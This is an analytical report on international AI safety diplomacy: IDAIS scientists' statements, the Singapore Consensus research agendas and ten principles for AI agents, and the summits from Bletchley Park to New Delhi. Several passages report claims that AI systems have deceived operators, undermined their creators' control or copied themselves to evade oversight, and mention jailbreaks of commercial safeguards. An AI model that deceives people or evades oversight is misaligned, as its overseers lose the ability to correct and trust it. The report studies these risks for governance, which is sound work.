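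The 2025 dialogue in Shanghai focused on deception by AI systems. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarises the resulting statement, in which the signatories argued that some existing systems had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control. Earlier statements were mostly warnings about the future, but this one rests on experiments that other researchers can repeat and dispute. A test in which a model deceives its operators proves that it can deceive them, but is weaker evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

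The signatories asked for mandatory safety testing, systems designed to be safe from the start, and "Global Verifiable Red Lines" with an international body to coordinate verification. Verification is the important addition to the Beijing proposal, because neither China nor the United States is likely to accept a limit if it can't tell whether the other is keeping to it.

### London and the missing red lines

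The London statement of 2026 is about people misusing AI. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reprints it in English and Chinese. The signatories expected that within a year, by spring 2027, non-state actors with very little capacity of their own would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states, and they thought some damage was now likely. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly.

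Guest and colleagues had advised organisers to concentrate on AI systems that escape control and to spend little time on military uses such as cyberattacks, because national security makes people think about rivalry. The London participants discussed cyberattacks anyway, but only those by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors, whom the US and Chinese governments both have reason to stop.

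The signatories asked governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to write these into a legal compact. Defenders would get early access to new models so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers exploited them. The signatories also wanted companies that make custom DNA to screen every order, and developers of open-weight models, which can't be recalled once the public has downloaded them, to remove the most dangerous biological material from the training data.

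The signatories wrote that some frontier systems could already carry out offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. This is very close to the ability that the fourth Beijing line forbids. The remedy proposed in 2023 for a crossed line was to shut the system down. The London statement relies on testing, delays and identity checks, and does not use the term "red line" or call for a shutdown.

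This may be the more useful advice, since no government was about to switch off the leading models, but it is a retreat that the signatories didn't explain. Their request for money also became less specific. The Beijing signatories repeated the demand for a third of AI research budgets, those in Venice asked for research funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending, and those in London gave no figure.

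The English and Chinese versions of the London text also differ. The closing appeal has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake" in English, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese. The definitions of a non-state actor differ more in substance. The English note covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that mean to misuse AI, while the Chinese note covers anyone acting without a government's authorisation. A private hacking firm working under a government contract could fit the English definition, but not the Chinese one. Guest and colleagues warned in 2023 that experts could misunderstand each other when terms have different nuances in the two languages, and suggested shared glossaries.

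### Who signs

IDAIS lists who signed each statement, but not everyone who attended, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone refused to sign. The table counts the signatories of three meetings by where they worked at the time and by their main employer. It places Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat listed without an employer, under China.

| Signatories | Oxford 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Shanghai 2025 |
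|---|---|---|---|
| **Total** | **19** | **24** | **32** |
| China | 4 | 13 | 15 |
| United States | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Canada | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Elsewhere, or an international body | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Country not given | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Universities and research institutes | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| Companies | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Non-profits and similar groups | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Government or international bodies | 1 | 0 | 2 |
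| Employer not given | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The Chinese share depends on the host. It was about a fifth near Oxford, just over half in Beijing, 11 of 31 in Venice and just under half in Shanghai. Nobody on the first four lists has an employer in India, Africa or Latin America. Guest and colleagues had foreseen part of this difficulty when they wrote that, of the ten countries that produce the most AI research, only India is not China, the United States or a clear American ally.

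Very few signatories could stop a frontier training run. All four company signatories in Beijing worked for Chinese firms, including ByteDance and the AI developer Zhipu AI. Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who signed in Venice and Shanghai, is the only employee of a Western AI developer on any of the first four signatory lists.

The dialogues also separate officials from private experts less strictly than the label "Track II" implies. An executive of Singapore's media and technology regulator signed in Venice, and two people from a research academy under China's industry ministry signed in Shanghai. Guest and colleagues described the Beijing Academy of AI, later a partner in the series, as quasi-governmental and partly funded by the central government. They expected Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government than the Americans had to theirs, and thought this might limit what the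 Chinese participants could say. A Chinese signature may therefore be better evidence of what Beijing will tolerate than of the signatory's independent judgement.

Many people have also signed more than one statement. The first four statements carry 106 signatures from 58 people, and 21 of the 32 people who signed in Shanghai had signed before. Six people signed all four: Bengio, Yao, Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Gleave and Heide. Guest and colleagues noted that returning participants get to know and trust one another. However, repeated agreement among the same people adds little evidence about anyone else's views.

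The organisers also sign the statements. In Venice, four of the 31 signatories worked for the Safe AI Forum, and two more were the heads of FAR.AI and the Berggruen Institute. The founders also choose guests who are likely to be sympathetic, but the statements are still good evidence that senior Chinese and Western scientists can agree on a list of dangers.

### Where the red lines went

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched at the United Nations in September 2025, shows the clearest influence of the Beijing proposal. It urges governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. The questions and answers on its website name the Beijing statement as a precedent and cite Chinese and American scientists as the source of its example about self-copying. A World Economic Forum article (2025) on limits on AI behaviour also refers readers to the Beijing statement. Both cases document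 influence only on campaigners and commentators.

At least 16 of the 58 IDAIS signatories, including all four founders, also signed the Global Call. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists Gleave, Zhipu AI's Tang Jie and Brian Tse of the Beijing group Concordia AI. The idea therefore spread partly because its original proponents repeated it to larger audiences, which is a reasonable way to campaign but not a sign that others reached the same view independently.

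The Beijing red lines apply to what AI systems do or can do, while the campaign's examples also cover what people do with them, such as mass surveillance. The campaign doesn't endorse any particular line. Its organisers report that groups at six workshops in five countries all identified the same six dangers, three of which (autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children) are not on the Beijing list. They describe the convergence as independent, but their own campaign had brought the groups together. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports on one of the events, a London meeting of more than 140 people in December 2025. As of early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the campaign wanted by the end of the year.

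Influence on official texts is much harder to establish. In May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting, AI companies at the Seoul summit promised to define thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. In a speech there, which Concordia AI published, Tse urged a consensus on red lines. The timing is consistent with IDAIS having influenced the promise, but companies had already begun to write thresholds into their own safety policies. In Venice, the IDAIS signatories described their early-warning thresholds as building on those policies, so in this case the influence ran at least partly from the companies to the scientists. The idea of an obligatory shutdown is older still, and the Global Call's website traces it to guidelines from 2018.

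The Venice proposal for safety cases has a similar history. Four months earlier, 25 researchers had asked governments to require safety cases and to prepare rules that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities (University of Oxford, 2024). SciTechDaily's *Leading AI Scientists Warn of Unleashing Risks Beyond Human Control* lists the paper's authors, nine of whom signed at least one IDAIS statement. A government that now adopts safety cases could have taken the idea from that paper, from Venice, or from the aviation industry, which used them first.

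Two sources claim an effect on governments. Ya-Qin Zhang said after the Venice meeting that many governments, including China's, had consulted the statements when writing policy. Zhang is in a good position to know, but he is also a founder of the series and named no law or regulation. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, states that unofficial dialogues, such as those at Ditchley and Beijing, have informed official negotiations. This claim covers several statements at once and can't be tied to a particular decision. People close to the negotiations later credited the Pugwash conferences by name for two treaties, but nobody has yet given comparable testimony about IDAIS.

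The London signatories said that the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the two governments began talks on AI five months later. Hendrycks had signed the Shanghai statement. The timing suggests that the scientists' appeal may have contributed, but the governments had plenty of other reasons to talk, and only an official's account or a document from the preparations could show that the appeal was one of them.

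## The Singapore exchange on research priorities

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff met in Singapore to discuss which problems in AI safety most need research. Many had signed IDAIS statements, but the discussion here was limited to science. Singapore's government organised the event, called the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, and held it alongside ICLR, another of the largest machine-learning conferences. A second exchange followed on 18 and 19 May 2026, at a hotel on the island of Sentosa. Each meeting led to a long shared research agenda called the Singapore Consensus.

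The first exchange also had a political purpose. Max Tegmark, who helped to plan it, told Euronews (2025) that the Paris summit that February had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". The organisers write on the Singapore Conference on AI's web page, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, that the text's aim is "to demonstrate substantial consensus". By contrast, the organisers at Asilomar in 2017 had left open whether a shared vision existed. The aim of demonstrating consensus gave the Singapore organisers a reason to choose subjects on which they expected people to agree.

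### From draft to publication

An eight-member planning committee prepared a draft before the 2025 meeting. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), the draft drew on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, and on existing lists of research priorities. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK's AI safety institute had written some of those lists. The organisers sent the draft to all participants, who commented in writing and in person. After several rounds of changes, the final text appeared on 8 May, 12 days after the meeting.

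Starting from a draft was sensible, because a hundred people can't write a long technical report in a day. It also gave the committee and the writers most of the influence over the contents, because a participant can correct a sentence much more easily than add a missing topic.

The procedure in 2026 was similar. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists a steering committee of 14, including all four founders of IDAIS. The three lead writers, Stephen Casper of Harvard, Sören Mindermann of Cambridge and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI in Beijing, updated the 2025 text, and the committee and participants commented on it before publication in July. The host government was also involved in producing the text, as staff of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's media and technology regulator, helped coordinate the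 writing in both years.

Both texts name their contributors, but contributing is a much weaker commitment than signing. The contributors took part as individuals, and their views don't bind their employers. Neither text describes a vote or a final approval by each participant. Someone could have commented on the security of computer chips and ignored the pages on mental health. A listed name is good evidence that the person joined the discussion and was willing to be associated with the result, but not that they agree with every item.

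### Research that rivals can share

The agenda is based on the principle of "mutual interest." Companies and countries compete to build the most capable AI, but they also suffer from one another's failures. A criminal can use a model made in one country to attack people in another, and a serious accident at one company can turn the public against all of them. Each developer therefore gains when its rivals' systems become safer. Sharing a safety method also gives away almost no competitive advantage if the method does little to make a product more capable. Both texts compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but share safety information.

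Much of the argument comes from a 2025 study by Ben Bucknall and colleagues on areas of AI safety where geopolitical rivals could cooperate. Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum co-wrote that study and contributed to both Singapore texts.

The principle does not cover all safety research. Tegmark and colleagues suggest that a company might want to warn others if it finds that a new system could help criminals around the world, but that the methods for drawing out these abilities could be too sensitive to share.

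Filters for training data are one of the clearest examples in the 2026 text. A language model gains most of its knowledge during pretraining, when it learns from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. Some of that text is dangerous, such as instructions for making biological weapons. A developer can train the model to refuse questions about these weapons, but the knowledge is still there, and anyone who can download the model can train the refusals away. A filter checks each document before pretraining and discards the dangerous ones, so the model never learns from them. In one experiment that Casper and Mindermann cite, a model trained on filtered data was more than ten times as resistant to later attempts to teach it the missing biology as models protected by methods applied after pretraining.

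If an American developer gives such a filter to a Chinese rival, the rival's chatbot becomes no better at the work most customers pay for, but one fewer model could help a terrorist. In return, the rival could share a version that works well on Chinese text, which would be valuable because filtering web text in many languages is difficult.

Casper and Mindermann write that no developer benefits from having this material in its training data. That is plainly true of images of child abuse but less clearly true of biology, because the same laboratory instructions can be used for medicine or weapons. Even an accurate filter would discard a lot of harmless text. If 10,000 of a billion documents were dangerous, a filter that caught 99% of them and flagged one harmless document in a thousand would discard 9,900 dangerous documents and about a million harmless ones. Many of the harmless ones would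 probably be about biology, so a developer that skipped the filter might have a better product to sell to medical researchers. Anyone who obtained the filter could also use it to find dangerous documents on the web.

The 2026 text also argues that doubts about safety and reliability are holding back the adoption of AI agents, which raises a more general difficulty. If this is right, the first company to make its agents dependable will win customers, so it has a good reason to keep its method secret. The case for sharing is therefore strongest for dangers that threaten everyone, such as biological weapons, and weakest for everyday reliability, where a company gains by having a safer product than its rivals.

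### What the agenda covers

The 2025 text divides technical safety research into three areas:

- **Assessing risk** includes tests for dangerous abilities, studies of harm in ordinary use, and ways for outside auditors to examine a model without learning the company's secrets.
- **Building trustworthy systems** means specifying what a system should do, designing it to do that, and verifying that it does.
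- **Control after deployment** includes monitoring a running system, overriding its decisions, switching it off, and supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

The 2026 update added a fourth area, societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm that was not prevented. It explains that the growing number of incidents has shown that prevention alone is not enough. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* gives similar reasons for updating the agenda, citing AI-generated sexual content, scams and cyberattacks.

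Some of this change is rearrangement. The 2025 text already had a paragraph on resilience, and the methods for tracing AI-generated images and tracking models moved from the section on control. The new material includes a discussion of the institutions that society might need when AI agents trade and negotiate with one another.

Misuse is much more prominent in 2026. Casper and Mindermann cite a competition in which people found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. They also report that scientists broadly expect advanced hacking abilities to spread and disrupt cybersecurity within months.

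The spread of open-weight models makes misuse harder to prevent. The Singapore Consensus estimated that these models were three to twelve months behind the best closed ones. Methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge still work poorly, since a few hundred steps of retraining can bring the knowledge back. The Consensus calls for better unlearning methods and for tests of what a model could do after someone retrained it to cause harm.

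The Singapore Consensus observes that releasing some models could enable serious misuse, while keeping others closed could hinder science or concentrate power, but it does not say which models should stay closed. Its contributors included staff from Meta and Alibaba, which have both released open-weight models. Such companies lose little by supporting research on safer open models but could lose a great deal from a rule against releasing them, and the principle of mutual interest does not help decide whether to adopt such a rule.

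The 2025 text had a passage on agent foundations and on corrigibility, the problem of designing a powerful system that lets authorised people change its goals or switch it off. The 2026 main report has no such passage, so the agenda now omits theoretical work that already struggled to find a place at conferences.

The writers also changed their account of safety mechanisms in AI chips. In 2025 they discussed chips that could block a forbidden computing job. In 2026 they described chips that could certify who was running what, without revealing the model. They gave no reason for the change, but rival countries would probably accept a chip that provides evidence more readily than one that others could use to stop their work.

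### Ten principles for AI agents

A companion report, published with the 2026 agenda, deals with managing the risks of AI agents. It sets out ten principles:

| Principle | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | An agent has only the access that its current task needs |
| Traceable identity | Others can establish which agent acted, and for whom |
| Auditability | Records of an agent's actions reveal any tampering |
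| Validated deployment | Developers test an agent and release it in stages |
| Adversarial resilience | An agent withstands attacks, including attacks through its tools or other agents |
| Multi-agent stability | One agent's error does not spread through a group |
| Runtime assurance | Continuous checks detect an agent that strays outside its limits |
| Interruptibility | People can stop an agent, and it cannot prevent them |
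| Legibility | People can follow how an agent reached a decision |
| Human oversight | A person reviews actions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse |

Least privilege has the most support. An agent that books travel might need to read a calendar but not to delete email. Government guidance in Singapore and China recommends this principle, and Alibaba wrote a technical framework for authorising agents with the American companies Cisco and Okta. The report also describes Anthropic's argument that an agent needs one barrier around the computer's files and another around its network connection, because a compromised agent with unrestricted access to either could use it to get past the remaining barrier.

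This is stronger evidence of agreement than a list of contributors, because companies have spent money building these controls. However, the report describes its findings as exploratory and says practice is much less settled for groups of agents.

Human oversight of AI agents is difficult. Anthropic's data suggest that experienced users let agents act without approval more often, but also interrupt them more often. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to send reviewers so many requests that they get worn down and approve them without looking.

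The companion report leaves out agents that work exactly as engineered but effectively pursue the wrong goals. Many people in AI safety regard this as the central problem, and it is the problem good access controls are least likely to solve.

### Who contributed

The reports list contributors' employers but not their nationalities. The table counts everyone named, including committee members, writers and, in 2026, the secretariat. The figures for the United States and Singapore are approximate because several organisations work in more than one country.

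| People named | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Total** | **113** | **120** |
| Employer based in the United States | about 45 | about 35 |
| Employer based in Singapore | about 20 | about 30 |
| Employer based in mainland China | 15 | 22 |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI or xAI | 11 | 6 |
| Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance or Huawei | 0 | 4 |
| A national AI safety institute or the EU's AI Office | 10 | 5 |

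The biggest change is that people from large Chinese companies contributed. In 2025 the Chinese contributors came from universities, research institutes and Concordia AI, so the text was not evidence that Chinese industry shared its priorities. Four people from four companies are a small sample, but an agenda meant for competitors is more credible when competitors from both countries have worked on it. Nobody from DeepSeek is on either list, although the companion report describes the company's system for isolating agents.

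Some of the other changes are less significant than they seem. xAI's only contributor in 2025, Dan Hendrycks, returned in 2026 as a representative of the Center for AI Safety. Unlike the first four IDAIS lists, the 2026 list includes someone working in India, an official from the electronics ministry.

Euronews reported that leaders from 11 countries, including the United States, attended the first exchange. The 2025 text refers more cautiously to participants from 11 countries, and neither year's list names anyone from the US federal government. The number of contributors from AI safety institutes and the EU's AI Office halved, which matters because these bodies could put parts of the agenda into practice.

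The group is less closed than IDAIS. Only 36 of the 120 people named in 2026 had also contributed in 2025, whereas about two-thirds of the Shanghai signatories had signed an earlier IDAIS statement.

### How much of a consensus it is

The organisers made agreement easier by limiting the subject. Both texts exclude policy research, so contributors did not have to decide whether governments should license AI developers or whether anyone should stop training larger models. The contributors also recommend research on how to define red lines, which is easier to agree on than specific red lines such as the five that the IDAIS signatories named in Beijing.

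Besides discussing research, the 2026 document makes claims about politics and the near future. It argues that framing AI as a race between great powers is against the interests of every country's people, and warns that a major biological attack using AI may be possible "within months or years". A participant who agreed that biological risks need study might not accept either claim, but readers could easily assume that the word "consensus" in the title covers both.

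The texts describe disagreement only in general terms. Tegmark and colleagues wrote in 2025 that experts disagreed about the likelihood of losing control of AI, with opinions ranging from implausible to likely, and cited this as a reason for more research. The corresponding section in 2026 omits this passage, but describes assessing the risk as more a matter of prediction than of empirical science.

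Casper and Mindermann give the drawbacks of particular methods. For example, they warn that research on supervising very capable systems could also help companies build systems too capable for people to monitor. This is a serious objection to a popular line of safety research, but the text doesn't show how many contributors share it.

Neither text ranks its items. The 2026 version's guide for policymakers identifies urgent research in seven areas, from cyberattacks to child safety, but doesn't compare the areas. A funder with money for one project would learn that tamper-resistant models and better tests for hacking ability are both important, but not which should come first. Casper and Mindermann concede that "not all contributors agree on how to best prioritize" the research. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, a post on the OECD's AI website giving the host's view, nevertheless describes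 the 2025 text as reflecting the shared priorities of over 100 experts. It would be safer to say that the experts agreed these subjects deserve work.

### Whether anyone has followed the agenda

A funder may pay for research on topics in the agenda without having been influenced by it. The 2025 draft borrowed from the published priorities of AI companies and the British institute, so the same topics would appear in their later work even if nobody there had read the Singapore text.

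The 2026 companion report cites a June announcement by Google DeepMind, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, the British government research agency ARIA and others about multi-agent safety research. The 2025 agenda had recommended this kind of research, and staff from all three named organizations had contributed to it. The agenda may have influenced the funders, or their staff may have brought existing interests to Singapore.

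*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a web page from Singapore's AI safety institute, describes an evaluation the institute carried out with its Korean counterpart. The institutes gave AI agents 12 realistic tasks, such as customer service, and checked whether the agents leaked private data. Some agents completed the task correctly but still mishandled the data, which a test of task success alone would have missed. The agenda recommends this kind of cooperation, but the page does not describe the evaluation as a result of it.

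Both texts recommend that competitors share reports of serious AI incidents, which is the idea Singapore's government has promoted most directly. Lee (2026), in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, reports that a Singaporean minister, Tan Kiat How, argued in September 2026 for international agreement on safeguards, testing and incident reporting, even among countries that regulate AI differently. The following month, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot scheme for incident reporting at an online meeting of leaders, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Other governments' willingness to join will be a better test of the mutual-interest argument than Singapore's support, because they would have to report their own companies' failures to rivals.

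## Government summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Singapore needs other governments for its incident-reporting scheme. Heads of government and ministers have met to discuss AI at four summits since 2023. The British government began the series to deal with the dangers of frontier AI. At the fourth summit, in New Delhi, 90 countries endorsed a declaration that does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

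### Bletchley Park, November 2023

British prime minister Rishi Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) puts attendance at about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Four of the five official objectives concerned the risks of frontier AI and how to reduce them. The fifth was to show how safe development would help people use AI for good.

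The EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to a declaration on the opening day, so officials must have settled most of the wording beforehand. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. It expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and mentioned problems of control as well as misuse.

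The countries resolved only to identify and understand the risks and "as appropriate act", and each remained free to choose policies that suited its circumstances.

Some participants wanted to go much further, suggesting that governments might presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, or start testing models early in training. Others thought AI's effects on democracy, human rights and equality were just as urgent as the dangers of future systems. The UK government recorded "a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised" and left the more ambitious proposals for later summits.

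A smaller group met on the second day, made up of ten countries, the EU and leading AI companies, but not China, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The group agreed that governments should help test the next generation of models before release. This agreement was more concrete than anything in the declaration, but voluntary. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of four major developers had still not given the British AI safety institute the access they had promised.

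The summit had more lasting effects on institutions. Sunak's government used it to launch that institute, the first of its kind, and to commission a scientific report from Yoshua Bengio. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, credits a "Bletchley effect" with leading other governments to set up their own institutes.

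### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit together on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met online on the first day, and ministers met separately on the second. The leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals", so the agenda had begun to widen before the Paris summit.

The ten countries and the EU that had agreed on testing at Bletchley also signed the leaders' declaration. The Australian government published it with the other summit texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed a longer statement by ministers. Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. Brazil, China and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley text but did not sign this one, although China took part in the discussions, according to the consultancy Access Partnership.

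The ministers in Seoul described the dangers more precisely than anyone had at Bletchley, although their texts do not use the word "catastrophic". They recognised severe risks from models that could help non-state actors to obtain chemical or biological weapons, and from systems that evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. These dangers overlap with three of the five red lines that IDAIS scientists had proposed in Beijing two months earlier. The ministers planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for Paris, but they did not prohibit anything.

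Sixteen companies made a stronger promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) explains what each company agreed to do:

1. Publish a framework for measuring the risks of its most capable models.
2. State the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards.
3. Explain how it would keep its models below that level.
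4. "Not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not do so.

The fourth promise comes closer to a red line than anything else the summits produced, because it would oblige a company to stop. But each company sets its own threshold and judges whether its safeguards are good enough, with governments contributing only "as appropriate". A company that never wants to stop can keep the promise by setting a very high threshold.

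Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, signed the commitments, although the Chinese government signed nothing at the summit. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

### Paris, February 2025

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The change of name angered PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the most powerful AI systems. It wants summits to lead to a treaty, as international talks did for chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Before the meeting, it complained that safety would be only one of five tracks and that the summit's leader, Anne Bouverot, had compared fears about AI to fears that computers would fail in the year 2000.

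Participants from more than 100 countries attended the Paris summit, the first of these summits to discuss AI and energy. The final text, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), gave priority to access to AI, jobs, sustainability and avoiding market concentration. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul meetings and noted the companies' voluntary commitments, but the only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity". They did not mention catastrophic harm, loss of control or the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose.

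Even the number of signatories is uncertain. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports 58 countries. The Élysée list from the same day also has 58 states, but Estonia appears twice, which leaves 57. The list also includes several signatories that are not governments, such as the United Nations, Sciences Po (a university) and Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models).

China signed, but the United States and Britain refused, for almost opposite reasons. According to Singh and colleagues, the British government thought the text was unclear about global governance and did too little to address national security. The American position followed from the vice president's speech, which called for more attention to AI's opportunities and criticised European regulation as excessive.

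Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. That June, the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both now focus more on national security threats, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Some of these threats could be catastrophic, so the new names aren't evidence that either government had stopped studying the worst dangers.

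### New Delhi, February 2026

The AI Impact Summit was the first in the series to be held in the Global South. NeGD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, an Indian government blog, gives the dates as 16 to 21 February and attendance as about 600,000 people. That is some 4,000 times as many as at Bletchley, though the figures aren't directly comparable because the Indian event included an exhibition with more than 300 exhibitors. Twenty-two heads of state or government attended, along with delegations from over 100 countries.

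India focused the agenda on using AI, especially in farming, health care, education and public services. The summit produced an online collection of projects that other countries could copy, including software that Adalat AI developed for Indian courts and is now piloting in Africa. Announcements of investment in India attracted much of the attention. Nolan (2026) reports in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that the electronics minister expected more than $200 billion over two years, and that the event often felt "more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering".

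India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers of the declaration: 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. They include the United States, Britain, China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine.

The declaration commits the governments to very little. It contains the word "voluntary" ten times, and the governments mostly "take note of" projects, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging something without committing to it. On the dangers of AI, they agreed that it remained important to better understand "potential security aspects". An expert group at the summit had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools for testing AI systems. The governments instead recognised a "Trusted AI Commons", which appears to be much the same project with "safety" removed from the name.

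Little of the declaration depended on what happened at the summit. The Council of the EU circulated a draft, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), on 10 February, nearly a week before the summit opened. The draft is almost identical to the final text, apart from small corrections and a blank space for the endorsers. India published the declaration a day later than expected, with no visible change in substance.

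Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected central oversight of AI in his speech at the summit. The American government could still endorse the declaration because it creates no such oversight.

Thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, made new commitments to publish anonymous statistics on how people use their systems and to improve their testing in languages and cultures that AI developers have tended to neglect. Neither commitment is about catastrophic risk, but the second could still matter for safety. If a company tests its safeguards only in English, it may not discover that its chatbot answers a dangerous question in Bengali. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the language commitment a result of years of research and advocacy.

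### Dilution or a wider agenda

The summit titles changed from "safety" to "action" to "impact" as the number of endorsers grew. The table shows how the final texts changed, using Singh and colleagues' count of references to safety in each declaration. The count is crude because it includes mentions of earlier summits' titles, and for Seoul it covers only the leaders' text.

| Summit | Attendance | Who endorsed the text | References to safety | Most serious danger named |
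|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | About 150 representatives | 28 countries and the EU | 15 | Catastrophic harm |
| Seoul, 2024 | Leaders online, then a ministers' session | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU; ministers: 27 and the EU | 14 | Weapons and systems that evade oversight (ministers) |
| Paris, 2025 | People from over 100 countries | 57 or 58 countries, the EU and others | 6 | Harm to information integrity |
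| New Delhi, 2026 | About 600,000 people | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | 0 | None |

Many people in AI safety see this as dilution. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people in New Delhi had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but only in the corridors. On this view, the summits were valuable because they got the few governments able to restrain frontier developers to discuss doing so, and a text that 90 countries can sign doesn't replace those discussions if it contains no requirements for those developers.

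Singh and colleagues see the change as an opportunity. They argue that the early agenda put the concerns of the countries and companies building frontier models ahead of everyone else's. The United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, so most governments have no frontier developer to regulate. Their practical questions are whether AI works in their languages, whether they can afford it, and whether a foreign supplier can switch it off. Nolan quotes Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral, as saying that a foreign supplier could switch off European governments' AI too.

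This is a good argument for adding subjects, but not for removing catastrophic risk. The ministers' statement in Seoul covered both biological weapons and help for developing countries. Participants at Bletchley had also agreed that work on future dangers did not rule out work on present harms. A country without an AI industry still has good reason to care about a catastrophe that starts elsewhere.

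The claim that the summits began to address harms they had previously ignored also fits Paris much better than New Delhi. The Paris signatories discussed labour, energy, human rights and gender equality. In New Delhi, governments dealt with energy and access to AI, but their declaration doesn't mention bias, privacy or human rights. The Bletchley declaration, which is supposed to be narrower, mentions all three. The New Delhi summit mainly added attention to who benefits from AI, which the earlier meetings had neglected.

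The size of the group probably explains part of the change, because more governments could object to the wording. India won back the United States and Britain after Paris and brought in Russia, but with a text that contained hardly anything they would object to. Stuart Russell was still fairly positive, calling it "a good sign" that there were any company commitments at all and hoping that they would lead to binding agreements between governments.

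### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will hold the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* gives the summit's theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and includes safe use of AI among the priorities. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo.

The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) announces that Fabiola Gianotti will lead the work. She used to run CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Singh and colleagues suggest that Switzerland start talks on an institution like CERN for AI, which would audit models for countries that can't afford their own audits. They think the leading AI powers have little interest in a global watchdog.

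### The UN dialogue, Shanghai and the Paris Call

Several larger or rival forums met in 2026. The United Nations held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with all 193 member states as well as companies, researchers and civil society. A new UN scientific panel presented its first report there. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that six months of consultation beforehand produced more than 1,500 written submissions. Most groups ranked safety first. Only governments gave first place to capacity-building, which means developing the skills, equipment and institutions a country needs to use and regulate AI.

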